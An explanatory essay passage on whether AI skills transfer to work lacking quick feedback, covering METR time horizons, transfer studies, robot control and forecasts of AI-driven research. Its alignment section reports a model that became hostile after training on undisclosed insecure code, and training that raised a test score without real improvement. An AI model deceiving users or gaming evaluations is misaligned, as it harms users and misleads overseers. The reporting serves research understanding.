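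This is one reason drug development remains slow even when AI speeds up the design. Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, and says it took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a drug candidate. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. Lung capacity is itself an early measurement, and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that progresses over years. The company gave the drug to the first patient in its Phase 3 trial on September 9, 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

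### Longer tasks without a solution

Meanwhile, AI agents have become much better at long tasks. The research organisation METR measures this with a time horizon. People first do each task, so that its length in human working time is known, and METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)ᵏ)

When the task length equals the horizon, the chance of success is 50%, and k sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

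| Model | Length of task it could do, in human working time | When METR published the result |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | About 1.5 hours | April 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | December 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | February 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | November 2026 |

The latest result is from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had expanded its tasks by then, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of tasks the best models can handle now doubles about every 3.6 months.

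The exact figures are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) noted that people had been timed on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that systematic errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

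Sparse rewards have clearly not stopped progress on long tasks, but most of METR's original tasks came with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A task that takes a person a week may take an agent a day or two, and the result arrives almost as soon as the agent finishes. That makes it much easier to learn from than a quick decision whose result arrives long afterward.

The models did worse on METR's tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

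OpenAI measures the real work of its own researchers in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents finish a task without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole increase. People also still correct the agents. In September, eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. These corrections could be valuable for training because they show where an attempt went wrong hours before it ends.

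### Businesses, elections and court cases

Dwarkesh Patel's hardest examples combine a late result with a task that nobody can repeat. A developer can't run the same election a thousand times with small changes to the campaign. Patel asks what training environment could make an AI as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson. Johnson won the 1948 Democratic Senate runoff in Texas by 87 votes out of about 988,000. With a margin that small, almost any decision could have changed the result, so a developer can learn very little from the win about which decisions were good.

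Parts of these jobs do give quick feedback. A campaign can test two advertisements on random groups of voters, and a shop can try two prices. But an advertisement that raises donations may lose votes, which is the same problem CAST exposed. Courts have long records of cases, but most civil lawsuits settle, so the judgments come from an unusual minority. Opponents also adapt, so if every law firm used the same AI system, an argument that had won in the past might stop working.

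*New Frontier of AI*, a talk by Scale AI, which sells training data and environments, also names research planning and strategic decisions as areas where weak or delayed checks have limited progress. Scale proposes better rubrics, which can score a strategy right away but can't show how it will turn out.

Developers could also combine the experience of many agents. Suppose agents help run thousands of small shops, 80% of which normally survive their first year, and half the shops try a strategy that raises the survival rate to 82%. Telling that improvement from chance would take about 6,150 shops and a year of waiting. A large software company could plausibly collect that much data, but nobody could for Patel's example of building SpaceX, because so few companies have ever tried to build an orbital rocket.

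## Third disputed question: do skills carry over to work that has no feedback of its own?

Nobody can rerun an election or wait for thousands of rocket companies to succeed or fail, but people still learn to run campaigns and rocket companies because much of what they know from other work carries over. If AI systems can do the same, developers don't need a feedback signal for every kind of work. Researchers use the term "transfer" for improvement on tasks other than the ones a model trained on.

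In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel described how the leading laboratories are betting that skills will carry over. They use RLVR to train models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments, and expect them to learn general skills, such as planning, recovering from errors and working on an unclear problem for weeks. A model with these skills could learn an unfamiliar job within a single session. If the bet succeeded completely, a model that had never practised politics could give better advice than Lyndon Johnson about winning the 1948 Senate race.

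Supporters of the bet accept that training is wasteful. Patel estimates that models need about a million times as much data as people do, but a lab pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Supporters care instead about how fast a model learns within a session. New employees often take six months to become useful, and a large enough context window might hold the experience they gain in that time.

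Patel had doubted this for some time. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a dinner with a biologist who spends part of her time deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looks like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn this. Patel agreed, but pointed out that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that most jobs contain hundreds of such small tasks. Nobody will build a training program for each one, so a model has to pick them up as a person would.

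In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models already carried skills over from tasks a program can check to tasks it can't. He was almost certain that AI would come to match people at nearly everything, but his main remaining uncertainty was about tasks that can't be verified, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel.

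### Training on one subject and testing on others

The cleanest way to measure transfer is to train a model on one subject and test it on others before and after. A simple measure is

transfer = relative gain on other tasks / relative gain on the training subject

Suppose training raises a model's mathematics score from 40% to 60%, a relative gain of 50%, and its science score from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%. Transfer to science is the science gain divided by the mathematics gain, or 0.2. A negative number would mean the training lowered the science score.

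Maggie Huan and colleagues used a measure of this kind in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They compared more than 20 open models trained for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. Those models differed in many ways, so the researchers also trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, by two methods. The version trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities, while the version trained by RL carried its gains over well to other subjects and its outputs stayed closer to the original model's.

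Other researchers found less transfer. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), Chuxuan Hu and colleagues trained models by RL on one field at a time. The models improved a lot on similar tasks, but gains elsewhere were inconsistent and could vanish when a task required a different pattern of reasoning. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran RL on six subjects and found that mathematics, code and science benefited from training on the other subjects, while logic puzzles, simulation problems and questions about tables mostly needed their own training.

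Cheng and colleagues noted that mathematics, code and science are also the most common subjects in pretraining data. This fits the earlier evidence that RL mostly brings out abilities a model already has. Practice in mathematics may teach a model to check its work in chemistry, but it can't teach the model chemistry that was missing from its pretraining data. If so, skills will transfer least to fields where people have written little down, which often lack a feedback signal too.

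The laboratories' bet depends on variety helping, and DeepSeek tested whether it does. For V3.2, released in December 2025, its researchers generated more than 1,800 artificial environments with tasks such as planning a trip within a budget. In a side experiment, they trained the model by RL on these tasks alone, and its scores rose on three outside tests of customer service and software tools. RL on only code and web search did not raise those scores. However, a program can score all three tests.

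### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Transfer from one checkable subject to another saves developers some work, but they could have built a check for the second subject anyway. Transfer to open-ended work matters most, but there is much less evidence about it.

Some of the best evidence comes from DeepSeek's full account of R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, which gives scores after each stage of training. AIME is the mathematics competition mentioned earlier. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard contain the sort of requests people send to chatbots, and another language model judges the answers.

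| Training so far | AIME | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example solutions | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Then RL, mainly on checkable tasks | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Then imitation of a wider range of answers | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Then RL with automatic checks and preference rewards | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

RL on checkable tasks raised the mathematics score by 15 points, raised one open-ended score by about 6, and lowered the other by about 4. The open-ended scores improved greatly, by 25 and 17 points, only in the last stage, when open-ended requests got their own reward. The judges may have been partly rewarding writing style, and R1 is now an old model, but these results are hard to reconcile with strong transfer.

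RL can also make open-ended work worse. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张 summarises a September 2026 discussion in which John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that models return to the same story themes and character names after RL. A narrower range of outputs does little harm in mathematics, where a problem needs only one correct proof, but it is a problem in fiction, which needs varied plots.

Solving the Navier–Stokes problem took impressive transfer, but only within mathematics.

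### Language models in control of robots

The strongest apparent evidence for broad transfer comes from robotics. General language models have recently become surprisingly good at controlling robots, and some now outperform models built to do so.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks include playing a tune on a toy piano, pouring water for coffee and loading a dishwasher. For each task, the model gets five practice episodes in different scenes. It then moves to ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, keeping only the notes and code it has written. Its weights never change, so it has to learn to control the robot within the session, much as the laboratories' bet requires.

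GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. It never failed at playing the piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without pushing a package out of place. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

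Results on real robots are lower but rising quickly. 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports tests by the robotics company XDOF, in which models used a two-armed robot for 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time two months later. The newer model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

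Specialised robot models are losing their lead to general models. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) cites an Nvidia study in which an agent running GPT-6 Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time on a simulated benchmark, compared with 51.0% for specialised models. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot policies.

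Precise contact is still difficult. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The model chose where the gripper should go, and ordinary software worked out how to move the joints. When the model had to control a four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, it was too slow and kept going for only five seconds. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) also reports that Astra has to pause for seconds at a time before it moves.

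### Did Astra train on robot data?

Vedder writes that the models didn't learn everything from text, code and office tasks. If they had, these results would be excellent evidence for the bet. According to Vedder, GPT-6 Astra was the first publicly released model of its kind to be pretrained on first-person video and data from people operating robots remotely. Vedder credits this training for Astra's ability to control robots, but cites only the block-and-puzzle tests, which measure what Astra can do, not how it learned.

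OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under EU law, lists more than a million hours of video and doesn't mention robots. It describes a model that outputs text and was trained on audiovisual content through captions, transcripts and similar text. This is some evidence against Vedder's account. But the summary also lists private video from unnamed third parties and data that OpenAI and its vendors made for "a wide variety of tasks", and either category could include recordings of robots.

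OpenAI had a reason to collect such recordings. GizChina's *OpenAI is Training Robots in Secret* reports that about 100 people were operating robot arms to gather data for the company. In November 2026 OpenAI disbanded its separate robotics team. A spokesperson told Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, that its researchers had expected at the start of the year to build on video models such as Sora, but had since found that general models could be applied directly to robots. This explains the reorganisation but doesn't show what the general models were trained on.

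So outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's skill comes from transfer. If Vedder is right, the robot results mainly show the value of imitating relevant recordings on a very large scale. They would still matter for robotics, because a model could learn without scores for each robot task, though it would still have relied on robot data.

Some transfer still seems likely. Vedder's claim is about GPT-6 Astra, but Claude Fable 5.2 also succeeded in 43 of the 100 humanoid episodes, though Anthropic might have used similar data. The models in that test control the robot partly by writing code, a skill they can practise with automatic checks. Williams also links Astra's results to its sudden improvement in 3D modelling on a computer. Designing a gearbox, for example, requires a good deal of spatial knowledge, which helps more with handling a block and a bowl than with handling wet dishes.

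Factories may show how far skills carry over. O'Shei cites the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake, who points out that robotics companies collect factory-floor data that general datasets can't reproduce.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

Alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, also tests transfer. Developers can score the model's behaviour in only a small number of situations, but they want it to behave well in all the others.

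In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. The training carried over even though giving advice is quite different from facing the temptation oneself. It also helped to train on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

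Training directly on cases like those in the test was less useful. It improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would have thought the method worked.

An earlier experiment also suggests that the apparent reason for an action matters. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them it was insecure. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Training on similar code had no such effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code to use in teaching a security class. The model trained on the original examples had apparently learned something about what sort of assistant it was, as well as how to write insecure code.

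But wide carry-over isn't typical. In Anthropic's December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An unwanted trait such as reward-seeking may spread more easily than the one developers intended.

These findings are only indirect evidence about skills. A model can stop lying by choosing differently among things it can already do, but learning to run a company may require abilities it lacks. If even the easier kind of transfer often fails, developers shouldn't count on skills carrying over.

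### The route through AI research

Checkable tasks could also make up for missing feedback through AI research. Developers can quickly measure whether a new training method works, so AI systems could get very good at this research and then invent methods that let models learn from far less experience.

The agent that closes a company's monthly accounts would take 33 years to learn the job if it needed 400 attempts. If better learning methods cut the number of attempts to four, it would take four months, even though the feedback would be just as slow.

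Patel used to think this very unlikely, and in December 2025 called it "super implausible" that an AI without a child's basic ability to learn would solve a problem that had occupied people for most of a century. The labs' own behaviour seemed to support this view, because they were teaching models to make PowerPoint slides, a skill that isn't needed to automate an AI researcher. In June 2026 Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that models had improved mainly through more and better data, with little clear progress in how efficiently they learned from it.

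Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

The speed of progress in mathematics was an important reason. The models were solving hard problems through extreme persistence and by combining ideas from neighbouring fields, and Patel thinks AI research rewards the same abilities. For instance, the researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier, because some had already seen the value of its main ingredient.

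Patel also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up research. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks there was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Patel's view has changed less than the dates suggest. Patel still thinks current models are worse than people at almost everything, and remarks in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do a video editor's job. Patel has become much more confident that narrow skill in AI research is enough to produce general ability later, but no more confident that today's skills already carry over.

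### Objections and a slower forecast

In the same discussion, Patel answers an objection from Cindy Wu. Wu wrote that a machine can optimize for a measure only after somebody has defined it, and that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that models can't cheat. Patel replies that good measures of general progress exist. The basic one in pretraining is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Others include how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel adds that improvements found on one task have often helped on many, as with the transformer, which began as a better way to translate.

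Wu's point about data is harder to answer. A study that Patel helped fund compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Patel replies that the data improved mainly through better filtering and better ways of generating artificial text, and that AI researchers can develop both without being experts in any other field.

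That works where there is plenty of text to filter, but it helps less in fields where little has been recorded. It also fits poorly with the overall argument, because this kind of data improves a model without reducing the number of attempts it needs to learn something new. Fast AI research could produce excellent models that still need 400 attempts at the accounts. The indirect route makes up for missing feedback only if the research improves learning efficiency.

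Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, raises a related doubt in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He agrees that AI will become superhuman at much of the engineering within a few years, making experiments far easier, but he doesn't expect this to make models very different in kind. In the discussion that 张 summarises, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten separates research with a clear target from research where nobody can set the target in advance. His example of the second kind is the decision to train a model to predict huge amounts of ordinary text when a leading laboratory was trying to reach intelligence through games. Quick measurements help much less with such decisions.

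Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI systems will set off a very large acceleration over the next three years by improving their own software with a fixed supply of computing. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both accept that AI helps with AI research, but Erdil doubts that the evidence shows each improvement leading to the next for long enough to produce such an acceleration.

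Erdil still expects a lot of progress soon. Erdil thinks that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

### Tests on work that models have never practised

A lab could test the direct bet by leaving one field, such as contract negotiation, out of a model's training. It would train one copy of the model on every checkable task unrelated to that field. It would train a second copy with the same amount of computing, but use some of it on negotiation tasks scored by experts. Other experts would judge both copies' negotiation work without knowing which was which. If the original model scored 40, the first copy 55 and the second 70, general training would have brought half the benefit of direct feedback. Repeating the test with more and more varied training would show whether that share was rising.

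For robots, the most useful step would be to disclose what the training data included. A developer could state that a model was trained without any recordings from robots or from cameras worn by people, then compare it on the humanoid tasks with a copy trained on such recordings. The dishwasher and laundry tasks would be the most informative, since current models nearly always fail them.

Testing on games costs less, but games don't stay new for long. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out, designed to measure how well an AI handles unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it. That could mean Astra learns new games very well, or that its training included many similar ones. Erdil's forecast about Steam will be easier to interpret if people test it on games released after the model's training ended, and record how many hours of play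 the model needs as well as whether it wins.

The number of attempts matters even more for the indirect route. Researchers could keep a set of unfamiliar jobs secret and record how many attempts each new generation of models needs to reach a fixed standard. If AI research is making models better learners, that number should fall steeply, even for jobs that no lab has tried to teach. If final scores keep rising but the number of attempts barely changes, the progress is still coming from data, and work without feedback will remain hard to learn.
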